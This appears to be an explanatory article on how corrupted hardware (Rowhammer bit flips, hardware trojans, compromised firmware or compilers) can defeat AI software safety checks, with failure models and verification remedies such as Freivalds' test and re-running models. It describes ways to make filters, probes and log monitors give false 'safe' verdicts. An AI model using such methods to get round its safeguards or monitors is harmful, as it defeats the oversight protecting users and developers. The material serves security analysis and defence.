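# Hardware compromise of AI systems: how corrupted chips, memory and firmware can defeat software safety checks

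## What an AI system runs on, and where its safety checks sit

Hardware compromise of an AI system means tampering with the machine its software runs on. This hardware layer includes the chips that do the arithmetic, the memory and boards around them, and the firmware, a low-level program stored in a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. Security specialists have dealt with corrupted machines for decades, and the problem matters for AI because developers keep their systems safe largely with software. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, place filters around it, monitor what it does and restrict who can use it. These are all software checks, meaning safety measures that run as programs. If the hardware returns wrong numbers, a check can give the wrong answer even if its code is correct.

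Developers need stronger protections as models become more capable. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and reported that it had therefore significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

### A model is stored numbers and arithmetic

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and runs them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For Claude models, the software picks at random from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

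The arithmetic depends on the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Most of it is matrix multiplication, in which the hardware multiplies each weight in a row by the matching number in the input, adds up the products, and repeats this for the next row. A trained refusal comes from this same arithmetic, not from a separate written rule that the model looks up. Training has adjusted the weights so that, after certain kinds of request, the tokens of a refusal are more probable than the tokens of an answer.

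Many filters have the same makeup, and one of them is small enough to write out. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a linear probe, a check that uses the intermediate numbers (activations) which the main model has already computed. The basic form of the probe estimates the probability $p$ that an exchange is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

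Here $\psi$ is the list of activations at the current token, $W$ is an equally long list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A toy probe with two activations, $\psi = (3, 1)$, and with $W = (2, -1)$ and $b = -4$, produces a sum of $6 - 1 - 4 = 1$. This gives $p \approx 0.73$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the exchange. If the memory returns −2 instead of 2 for the first weight, the sum becomes −11, $p$ falls to about 0.00002, and the exchange passes. In the usual floating-point formats, 2 and −2 differ only in the sign bit. The program still runs as written and raises no error. A real probe has far more than two weights, so one wrong sign would usually matter much less, and only experiments can show how few changes it takes to upset a full-sized model.

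### One request, down and back

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that handle a question typed on a chat page into application, software and hardware layers.

The question goes to the application, which looks up the user's account, determines which documents and tools the account can access, and often adds material from a database to the question. A filter then checks the text. The filter may be a guardrail model, which classifies the text as safe or unsafe, and some systems add a component that rewrites the prompt to remove suspicious parts. The remaining text goes to the main model.

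In a framework such as PyTorch, a model is a description of arithmetic. A compiler translates it into instructions for a particular accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, such as a GPU or TPU. The translation differs from chip to chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations. The driver, a program that lets the operating system control a device, passes the compiled code and the data to the accelerator. The operating system controls which memory each program may use. Below the operating system, firmware starts the devices and then manages functions such as their power.

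At the lowest level, the accelerator fetches weights from memory cells, which store each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and multiplies them by numbers derived from the question. Large models don't fit on one chip. Anthropic spreads its own across tens of chips or more, so intermediate results also travel over the links between chips.

On the way back up, the accelerator produces the probabilities, the software picks a token, a filter may examine the text so far, and the model computes the next token. A reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred such rounds. The application cannot check the memory cells directly at any stage. When a program reads a weight, it gets whatever value the layers below return.

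### Where the checks run

Filters have moved closer to the main model over time. An earlier Anthropic system had one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for replies. Attackers got around it by scattering fragments of a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in metaphors that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together while the model is still writing the reply. Their final system adds the linear probe, which screens all traffic using little compute and sends anything it flags to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

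This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. That's a strong result against text attacks, the only kind tested, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform on a machine that multiplies incorrectly. Because the probe takes the model's activations as input, any corruption in them also reaches the probe.

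A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. Comparing checksums can show that the weights were intact at that moment, but memory can change afterwards.

| Software check | Where it runs | What must hold beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Inside the main model, on the accelerator | Memory returns the weights that the developer trained, and the chip multiplies them correctly |
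| Input, output or exchange filter | Usually a separate model with its own weights | Those weights are intact, and the filter gets the same text as the model or the user |
| Linear probe | On the main model's activations | The activations are correct, and so are the probe's weights |
| Monitor | A program or model that examines logs and actions | The logs match what happened |
| Access rule | The application and the operating system | The processor compares identities correctly and keeps programs out of each other's memory |
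| Checksum | Usually an ordinary processor, often when a file loads | The bytes under comparison are the ones the accelerator will use, and the comparison comes out right |

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers commonly sort failures by the property that breaks. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines confidentiality as data reaching only the people or programs with permission to have it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Integrity means that data and computation are what they should be, and the cause of a change doesn't matter. Ross Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, counted a database as having integrity if neither an enemy nor an accident has corrupted it.

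For AI systems, Banerjee and colleagues apply integrity to the weights, the text of the query, the databases, the tools and the connections between them. They list safety, the absence of harmful or incorrect output, as a separate property. This separation is useful because it distinguishes a breach of integrity, such as altered weights in a filter, from its consequence, such as a dangerous answer that the filter lets through.

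Hardware flaws can also leak confidential information. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes such a flaw in AMX, an accelerator that Intel builds into its server processors. To save power, AMX shuts down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when AMX is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has to power up from its deepest idle stage. Some models stop partway through their layers once they are confident enough, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Stopping early changes how recently the model used AMX, so another program on the same processor core can time its own AMX multiplications and infer whether a given input was probably in the training data.

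On a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 24 layers and an exit after the twelfth, the method was right 81% of the time. It recognised 78% of the training examples and mislabelled 16% of the others as training examples. The signal was also present inside Intel's SGX enclaves, protected areas meant to keep out even the operating system. But the setup was unlike a large chatbot on a rack of GPUs, because the test model was small, the attack needs a model that exits early, and the attacker's program in this experiment had to share a core with the model.

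The researchers' accounts of the remedy also differ somewhat. In NC State's press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, one of them says that an update cannot simply patch a hardware flaw. Yet Kalyanapu and colleagues themselves report that Lenovo issued a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most critical variants. They also propose resetting AMX whenever the processor switches between programs, which would use 2% to 12% more power. The flaw therefore seems partly patchable, though a full fix would be hard and would increase power use.

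This attack leaks information, but it changes no weights and causes no multiplication errors, so it doesn't make any check give a wrong result. Whether corrupted hardware can defeat a safety check is a question of integrity, which is the subject from here on.

### "Trusted" means able to betray

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of all parts whose failure can break its security. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) quotes the definition from the US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria, which includes hardware, firmware and software. For a chatbot with a filter, the base contains the filter's code and weights, the compiler, the driver, the operating system, the firmware, the accelerator and the memory. A chart tool with no access to any of these is outside the base, because it can crash without harming the filter.

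Anderson adopted the US National Security Agency's (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. "Trusted" therefore describes exposure, unlike in everyday English, where it is praise. Anderson's example is an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee was trusted because he held the agency's secrets, but he was not trustworthy. Gollmann more bluntly called trusted components "those that can hurt you". Saying that a filter trusts its GPU thus means that a bad GPU can ruin the filter, and showing that the GPU is good takes separate evidence.

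Evidence that one component can be trusted usually comes from another. Start-up firmware can verify the operating system, and the operating system can verify the application. The component that starts this chain, usually in hardware, is called a root of trust, and the trustworthiness of everything else derives from it. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives two slightly different definitions. One requires "highly reliable" components that are secure by design, while the other requires only a starting point that people trust implicitly. NIST's *Hardware root of trust* entry adds the function that matters most for AI checks, maintaining the integrity of information.

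In a 2004 glossary cited by Gollmann, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined a root of trust as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect when it doesn't. Gollmann objected that the group then wrote as if trusted components implied a trustworthy platform. The objection still applies to attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs, because the signature is only as trustworthy as the component that made it.

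### Flaw, fault and compromise

Anderson described security engineering as building systems that stay dependable in the face of "malice, error, or mischance". People easily confuse these three kinds of trouble because all of them can produce a wrong number.

A software flaw is an error in the instructions. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the best token was dropped from consideration. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The TPUs worked correctly, but the instructions they ran were faulty.

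A hardware fault can be accidental, as when a particle from space strikes a memory cell and changes a stored 0 to a 1. Engineers call this a bit flip. The program's instructions are correct, nobody caused the fault deliberately, and the machine in the next rack still works normally.

In a deliberate hardware compromise, an attacker tampers with hardware or exploits a weakness in it. The attacker may add a hidden circuit to a chip before it ships (a hardware trojan), or flip bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing the rows next to it (Rowhammer). Banerjee and colleagues used Rowhammer as one part of a longer attack that got a harmful prompt past a guardrail model. The memory left the factory with this weakness, but the case is a compromise because someone exploited it on purpose.

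Software flaws, random faults and deliberate attacks need different remedies. A patch removes a software flaw from every machine that has it. Repeating the calculation on another machine helps a good deal against a random fault, because the same accident is unlikely to happen twice. Repetition is less reliable against an attacker, who can choose which numbers to change and when, and may be able to reach both machines.

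The three are harder to tell apart from the outside than to define. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer might well have suspected a bad chip. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

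Lists of known attacks on AI have also been slow to include deliberately caused hardware faults. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes Rowhammer among its eleven attack types and compares its list with two widely used catalogues. It found no counterpart to Rowhammer in MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. The only match in NIST's taxonomy was model extraction, the theft of a model, which is a breach of confidentiality.

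## The argument that a software check is only as trustworthy as its hardware

Since the early 1970s, security engineers have argued in various forms that a software check deserves no more trust than the machine that runs it. The claim is easier to test with its premises written out:

1. A check's verdict is a physical state that hardware produces.
2. Whoever controls the hardware can make that state differ from what the program specifies.
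3. Software learns about its hardware only through that hardware.

Therefore a check cannot certify the machine it runs on, and its assurance cannot exceed the machine's.

The first premise is hard to dispute. When a filter marks an exchange as harmful, the mark is stored as electrical charge in a memory cell or in a register, a small store inside the processor. The filter's code specifies which mark each input should get, but the hardware has to produce it.

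How well the second premise holds depends on how much of the hardware the attacker controls. Someone who controls the processor that compares a filter's score with its threshold can change "unsafe" to "safe", while someone who controls only the power supply can crash the machine but would struggle to choose a verdict. Many attackers would fall in between, controlling perhaps one row of memory or one accelerator out of dozens. The premise is therefore strongest for hardware on the path from the input to the verdict, and it weakens as the attacker controls less.

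The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose a program tests its processor by multiplying known numbers and comparing the products with stored answers. The processor itself does the multiplying, fetches the stored answers and makes the comparison. If a corrupt processor multiplies correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards, the program receives the same readings that a sound processor would give it, so it reports a pass in both cases.

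A self-test cannot certify the hardware it runs on, but a pass is still evidence that the hardware works if nobody has designed it to evade the test. Suppose 1,000 of a million machines are bad, and a self-test catches 90% of the bad ones. Of the 999,100 machines that pass, 100 are bad, which is about one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. If an attacker built all the bad machines to work correctly during tests, all 1,000 pass and the share stays at one in 1,000. Self-tests are therefore worth running to detect wear and accidental faults, but they provide little evidence about tampering by an attacker who anticipated them.

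Repeating the computation on other machines, or having a separate machine verify a mathematical proof of the result, can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the original hardware.

### Four texts, and only one broken processor

The US Air Force commissioned a panel to work out how people with different security clearances could share computers. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) was the result. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to take over the operating system. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do.

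The panel required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big to meet the third requirement. That requirement is also a problem for AI filters. A developer can route every request through a filter, but a filter made of millions or billions of learned weights is far beyond complete analysis.

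The study's panel defined the checking mechanism as a combination of hardware and software, so the hardware must be tamper-proof too. Yet in the section on what the principles leave out, the panel wrote that the model "assumes properly operating or fault tolerant hardware". It added that, in its experience, hardware failure had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. Elsewhere it warned that someone could hide a trap door, a secret way around the security controls, in the hardware and software underneath an application. It also thought that some uses might require manufacturers to produce both the hardware and the operating system in a controlled environment. The study described how security depends on hardware, but it didn't test any hardware.

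Karger and Schell, two Air Force officers, did that soon afterwards in their *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), which they reprinted with a commentary as *Thirty Years Later* (2002). Multics was an operating system designed for security from the start, and they considered it the most secure that industry then offered. They wrote a program called the subverter, which once a minute ran one of 22 tests on the processor, such as trying to write to an area of memory without permission. It ran for 1,100 operating hours over a year on a Honeywell 645 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

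The subverter found no component failure that mattered for security, which fits what the 1972 panel had said about random faults. But during the work the officers noticed a worse problem, a design error. When a program used one particular arrangement of instructions, the processor skipped its permission check and let the program read or write memory it had no right to access. Honeywell told them informally that a modification at MIT had introduced the error, and that the company had then made the same modification to all its other 645s. Karger and Schell blamed careless hardware engineering. They estimated that finding the error took about 60 hours of work and $150 of computer time.

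This is good evidence for the first two premises, because the Multics software had set the permissions correctly and the processor ignored them. The defect was accidental, so it shows what faulty hardware does to a correct check, but not that anyone could cause such a fault on purpose. The evidence for the third premise is mixed. A program running on the 645 helped expose the defect, but it could do so because the defective circuit behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

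Their other demonstrations concerned software. They could change the copy of a user's identity that the system used for access decisions, while the list of logged-in users still showed the original name. They could alter a file and then reset its last-modified date, which administrators relied on to spot tampering. They also made a harmless change to Multics that could have been a trap door, and Honeywell distributed it to a machine at the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, even though the report had hinted at it. The officers concluded that passwords and audits were only "security blankets" as long as the controls beneath them didn't work. In the 2002 commentary they applied this to intrusion detection, since an attacker who subverts the operating system under a detector can selectively bypass the detector. A monitor that reads an AI system's logs can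 be bypassed in the same way.

Honeywell's *Multics Data Security* praised Multics for having the best data security of any large general-purpose computer system. It also warned that the way a manufacturer builds hardware may offer opportunities for trap doors.

The best-known statement of the idea is about a compiler for ordinary source code. Karger and Schell had suggested that a corrupt compiler could insert trap doors into an operating system and preserve its own corruption whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

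Thompson first changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and produced a version that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes again. After compiling the altered compiler once, he could restore the clean source. Compiling that source with the corrupt compiler then produced another corrupt compiler, and a reviewer would find no trace of the changes in any source code.

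Thompson's compiler attack was entirely in software and ran on hardware that worked correctly. He mentioned hardware only once, remarking that he could equally have chosen microcode, the low-level program inside a processor that carries out its instructions. He thought that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels and that a well-installed one in microcode "will be almost impossible to detect", but he reported no experiment to support this judgement. Extending the argument from compilers to chips is still reasonable, because in both cases the reviewer examines a program but something else determines what the computer does.

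Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the NSA (1998) applied the same reasoning to operating systems in *The Inevitability of Failure*. They expected security efforts of the time to fail because people wrongly assumed that applications could be secure on top of the protections in mainstream operating systems. Their argument supports the general claim that a layer can't make up for a weak layer below it, but it isn't evidence about chips. Of the four texts, only Karger and Schell's reports a defect in an actual processor. Evidence that attackers can exploit or create such defects has to come from later experiments.

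### What shared hardware does to the miss rate

The argument so far treats hardware as either sound or corrupt. A developer usually can't know which, so a version that uses probabilities is more useful.

Suppose that a harmful request has to get past $n$ filters. Each filter misses a share $m$ of harmful requests, and on sound hardware the misses are independent of one another. All the filters run on the same hardware. Let $p$ be the chance that this hardware is compromised, and $q$ the chance that, if it is, all the checks fail. The total miss rate is then

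$$P(\text{miss}) = pq + (1-p)\,m^n$$

The first term covers compromised hardware that takes every filter down. The second covers sound hardware on which every filter happens to err, and it contains $m^n$ because the chances of independent events multiply. (The formula leaves out the case where the hardware is compromised, the checks survive, and the request slips past them anyway. That adds at most $pm^n$, or one in a billion in the example below.)

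Take three filters with $m = 1\%$. On perfect hardware they would all miss the same request once in a million times, since $0.01^3 = 0.000001$. Now let $p = 0.1\%$ and $q = 1$:

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.001001$$

The miss rate is about 0.1%, roughly a thousand times the rate for perfect hardware, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A fourth filter shrinks the second term a hundredfold but does not change the first, so misses per million harmful requests fall only from 1,001 to 1,000. Halving $p$ instead would reduce them to 501.

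Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The formula also gives a rough idea of when to stop adding filters. Its two terms are about equal when $m^n = pq$, or $n = \ln(pq)/\ln m$. For these numbers $n$ is 1.5, so with two filters the hardware already matters more than the filters' own mistakes.

The results change greatly if $q$ is lower. The table gives misses per million harmful requests, with $m = 1\%$ throughout and $p = 0.1\%$ in the last three columns.

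| Filters | Perfect hardware ($p = 0$) | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 | 200 | 110 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 | 101 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With $q = 0.01$, a third filter is well worth having again, because it cuts the misses from 110 to 11.

An accidental fault would rarely disable every filter while leaving the model able to write a useful answer, so $q$ should be very small for accidents. Blocking a reply whenever a filter crashes or fails to respond also lowers $q$, because an attacker then has to make the filters wrongly return "safe" and can't succeed just by crashing them. For a deliberate attack on the filters, $q$ could be close to 1. Accidents and attacks therefore have to be estimated separately, since multiplying the $p$ for accidents by the $q$ for attacks would give a meaningless number.

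The location of the filters also matters. Suppose a developer moves one of the three to a second machine, which also has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, independently of the first. If the first machine is corrupt, the moved filter still catches 99% of harmful requests, so the total falls from 1,001 misses per million to about 12. In this example, moving a filter reduces misses far more than adding one. The calculation assumes that nobody compromises both machines together, which is doubtful if they contain the same model of chip from the same factory. It also assumes that the moved filter checks the same text the user will see, but a corrupt first machine could send it something else.

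The example's numbers are only a rough guide, mainly because real filters are not independent even on perfect hardware. Developers may train them on similar data, and a prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to pass one filter may also pass the next. If all three filters miss the same 0.5% of harmful requests, about 0.6% get through in total, and hardware accounts for only a sixth of that. The example assumes independent filters, so it may overstate how much hardware matters.

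The value of $p$ is a guess too. Testing can raise it by finding a compromise but can't easily lower it to zero. The 1972 panel made this point about "tiger teams", groups that the military paid to break into its own systems. When such a team fails, James Anderson wrote, one can say only that the system's security is unknown. That may be slightly too harsh, since a long and competent attempt that finds nothing should count as a little evidence of security. But it is evidence only about the kinds of attack the team tried, and typing prompts into a chatbot doesn't test for attacks on its chips.

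An average can also hide how the misses are spread. A $p$ of 0.1% could mean that one machine in every thousand is corrupt, so a small part of the traffic always goes unfiltered. It could also mean a one-in-a-thousand chance that a flaw in a common chip has corrupted every machine at once. The formula gives the same average miss rate in both cases, but in the second, the developer will most likely see almost no misses, and will otherwise lose every filter on the same day. Anyone worried about catastrophes should care much more about the second case.

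### Can a chip know what to corrupt?

A natural objection to the second premise is that a chip processes bits without any information about what they mean. An accelerator uses the same circuits to multiply and add whether the request is for a sonnet or a poison, and no label on the numbers distinguishes the two. A chip's designers may finish their work years before anyone trains the model that will run on it. Developers replace the weights with every release, and a compiler may arrange them differently in memory each time. It's therefore hard to see how a circuit could identify the multiplications involved in a refusal.

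An attack only requires the chip to match a pattern, not to understand it. Thompson's compiler matched a pattern in some text, and only Thompson knew that the pattern identified the login program. Karger and Schell hid a trap door in Multics that compared 72 bits of its input with a stored key and activated only if they matched. There are $2^{72}$ possible keys, so trying them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. Ordinary testing would practically never set off the trap door, but an attacker who knew the key could do so at the first attempt. Both of these attacks used software, but a circuit can also easily compare 72 bits.

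The attacker doesn't have to know the target in advance either. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) presented processors with hidden circuits that can support many attacks, rather than one fixed at the design stage. The team built two such designs into a real system and used them to demonstrate several attacks. In the version covered in the news, a programmable processor running Linux had been set up to inject malicious firmware into the chip's memory. An attacker with this kind of access could wait until a model exists, study it, and then decide what to corrupt. A hidden circuit might also recognise the machine-code pattern that compilers produce for certain safety checks.

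According to a magazine report that the University of Illinois reproduced in *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware*, the attack would take a lot of work in the real world and would then be virtually undetectable. This is a journalist's summary of one laboratory demonstration, so its conclusions deserve some caution, especially "virtually undetectable".

The objection has some force, but the gap between bits and meanings protects the learned part of a system better than the ordinary program that acts on its output. A trained refusal is spread over a great many weights, so an attacker who wanted to remove it through hardware would need to know the weights and find out which ones to change. The code around the model is a much easier target. A program compares a filter's score with a threshold and then either continues or stops, and that comparison may be a few instructions that stay the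 same between releases.

How well attackers can aim also depends on when they have access to the chip. Someone who alters a chip at the factory and can't communicate with it afterwards has to guess years ahead what software it will run. If the guess is bad, the added circuit does nothing useful. A circuit that instead corrupts numbers at random will also spoil harmless answers, and customers will complain. Attackers can aim best if they can reach the machine while a known model is running on it, or if they left themselves a channel into the chip. The objection is therefore a reason to put $q$ in the formula well below 1 for an attacker who can't aim, but a much weaker one for an attacker who can.

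### Is this a problem for AI or for all computers?

The three premises apply to payroll software, hospital records and the Air Force's shared computers of 1972 as much as to AI. A critic could fairly object that the argument therefore proves too much. Banks rely on processors that nobody has fully inspected, and this mostly works. If that is acceptable for money, the critic could ask why a chatbot's filter should be different.

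This is logically correct. The argument can't show that AI systems have a special weakness, and anyone who presents it as a discovery about AI is mistaken. The same weakness could still be harder to notice in an AI system, or disable more safeguards at once. There are three reasons to think so, some better than others.

A language model's wrong outputs can look plausible. An error in a bank's ledger tends to surface because the books don't balance or a customer reads the statement. But a language model with slightly wrong numbers in it may recover and go on writing fluent paragraphs, as Claude often did during Anthropic's compiler bug.

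Plausible errors are even harder to notice in a filter, because harmful requests are rare. Cunningham and colleagues' system flags 0.05% of requests, so a broken copy that called everything safe would agree with the working one on 99.95% of them, and its wrong verdicts would look exactly like its right ones. Someone counting flags could catch this failure fairly easily, because a working filter should flag about five requests in every 10,000 and has only about a 0.7% chance of flagging none. Counting wouldn't help if the filter failed only when a request contained an attacker's key, because it would keep its usual flagging rate. This reason seems sound, though plausible errors are not unique to AI, since a weather simulation or a credit score can also be wrong without looking wrong.

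Filters also often run on the same machine as the model they guard, and the linear probe even uses the model's own activations. This arrangement has advantages, but it raises $q$. Developers could build these systems differently, though, so the higher $q$ is more a design problem to fix than a reason to think AI is inherently worse off.

The third reason is that learned weights have no specification to compare them with. A programmer can specify that a payroll program should compute hours times rate less tax, or that a login check should accept only a matching password. But nobody can specify, independently of the weights, what score a filter should give a particular paragraph or which of many acceptable replies a model should produce, so a slight change in behaviour caused by the hardware doesn't break any rule.

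Because a model's behaviour has no full specification, it's hard to spot corrupted hardware by reading what the model writes. The arithmetic can still be checked, because once the weights and the input are fixed, so is the correct result of every multiplication, apart from small differences in rounding. A tester can run the same numbers through a second machine and see whether the results agree. The developer can also compare a copy of the weights with the originals.

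## Checking a computation from outside the machine that ran it

A corrupted machine can falsify the results of a test that it runs on itself, but a developer can also use a second machine to check the first. The argument's third premise, that software can get information about its hardware only through that hardware, fails when other hardware can repeat a computation or check its result. This is the strongest objection to the argument. Outside checks catch many faults and their overhead has been falling, though somebody still has to trust the hardware that does the checking.

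### Reliable results from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. (The lectures appeared in print in 1956.) His basic method was to feed the same data to three "identical machines" and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. Suppose each machine errs with probability $\eta$, and the component that counts the votes errs with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that the voted answer is wrong is then at most

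$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the error rate $\eta$ is 1% and the vote counter is perfect, voting lowers the error rate $\eta^*$ to about 0.03%. A vote counter that errs 0.1% of the time raises $\eta^*$ to 0.13% and causes most of the remaining errors. Von Neumann saw that a machine whose output comes from one final component can't be more reliable than that component. He got around this limit by carrying every signal on a large bundle of lines and reading the state of most of them, so that no single part decided the outcome.

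The formula holds only if the machines err independently. If a shared cause makes all three give the same wrong answer once in a thousand runs, the voted answer is wrong at least that often, and adding more machines with the same weakness doesn't help. Von Neumann also assumed that each part fails with a fixed probability regardless of its inputs and history, an assumption he called unrealistic. A hardware trojan violates it severely, because it may never fail on ordinary inputs and always fail on the attacker's.

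### A check that costs less than the work

Running every computation three times takes a lot of computing power. Blum and Kannan developed program checking in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). It tests whether a program's answer to one particular input is right, without establishing whether its other answers are. This suits suspect hardware, since a chip that multiplied correctly yesterday may not do so today.

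Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic, and Freivalds' test checks it with especially little computation because the verifier never has to multiply two matrices. Suppose a machine receives the matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns $C$ as their supposed product. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of 0s and 1s, multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. If $C$ is correct, $A(Br)$ always equals $Cr$.

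Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. There are four possible vectors:

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

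Two of the four vectors expose the error, and for matrices of any size at least half do. To see why, suppose that $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry in column $j$, and fix every entry of $r$ except the $j$th. Changing the $j$th entry from 0 to 1 shifts one component of $A(Br) - Cr$ by that nonzero amount. The component can't be zero both before and after the shift, so at least one vector in each such pair exposes the error.

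Each round with a fresh vector therefore halves the chance of accepting a wrong product, and after 20 rounds that chance is at most $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes $3n^2$ multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds take $60n^2$, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes $n^3$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the check takes 60/4,096, or about 1/68, as many multiplications as computing the product.

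The verifier has to choose $r$ after it receives $C$ and get its random numbers from a source the suspect machine can't influence. If the machine could predict that $r$ would be (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column without being detected.

When a language model writes a reply to one user, one token at a time, it mostly multiplies matrices by single vectors. *Maverick* (2026) points out that Freivalds' test saves nothing there, because the check takes as much computation as the multiplication. *Slalom* (2018) described a remedy for fixed weights $W$. The verifier picks a secret random vector $s$ and computes $s^\top W$ once. It then checks each claim that $y = Wx$ by comparing $(s^\top W)x$ with $s^\top y$. With 4,096 rows and columns, each check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million. *Slalom* keeps $s$ inside a protected area of an ordinary processor,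 and the untrusted chip does the heavy arithmetic.

### Rounding leaves room for small errors

Accelerators round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. For the same reason, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ may differ slightly even when the machine worked correctly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore recommends accepting any difference below a small tolerance if the test has to use rounded numbers.

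An error smaller than the tolerance then passes. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) measured this by corrupting a single element of a product on chips from Apple, AMD and NVIDIA. The test never caught errors of half the tolerance or less, caught 60% to 82% of errors equal to the tolerance, and caught every error at least 1.5 times the tolerance. A random fault that flips the sign or a high-order bit of a large number will usually cause an error well above the tolerance, but an attacker who knows the tolerance can stay below it. It is unclear how much harm errors below the tolerance can do, but a very small difference can change a filter's verdict when its score is close to the cutoff.

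The tolerance is hard to set well. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) calibrates it from honest GPU runs. This is practical, but it requires knowing which GPUs are honest, and a defect in all of them would widen the tolerance enough for the defect to pass the check. Veit calls it circular to take a tolerance from the measured error of the thing under test, and instead derives it from the number format and the operation.

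Veit also found that the test takes longer in practice than a count of multiplications suggests. Ten rounds at $n = 4{,}096$ should add about 0.7% to the running time, but on NVIDIA's H100 they added 8.1%, because the thin matrices in the test don't keep the chip busy. At $n = 1{,}024$ the check took almost twice as long as the multiplication itself. At $n = 32{,}768$ it added 0.48% with 32-bit numbers and 2.69% with BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The test raised no false alarms in 500 trials on correct products, but that only shows the rate is probably below 0.6% per multiplication, which isn't low enough for a model that performs hundreds of matrix multiplications for every token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) provides much stronger evidence, reporting no false rejections among about 4.2 million blocks and rows of honest GPU computation.

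### Running the model again

The most direct way to check a reply is to give the same prompt to the same model on another machine. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of the small differences between GPU runs have causes that an auditor can record, though many engineers regard them as unavoidable noise. Runs matched in every bit when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and number of requests processed together. The only real source of randomness Cankaya found was the atomic add, in which parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Few modern inference programs still use it.

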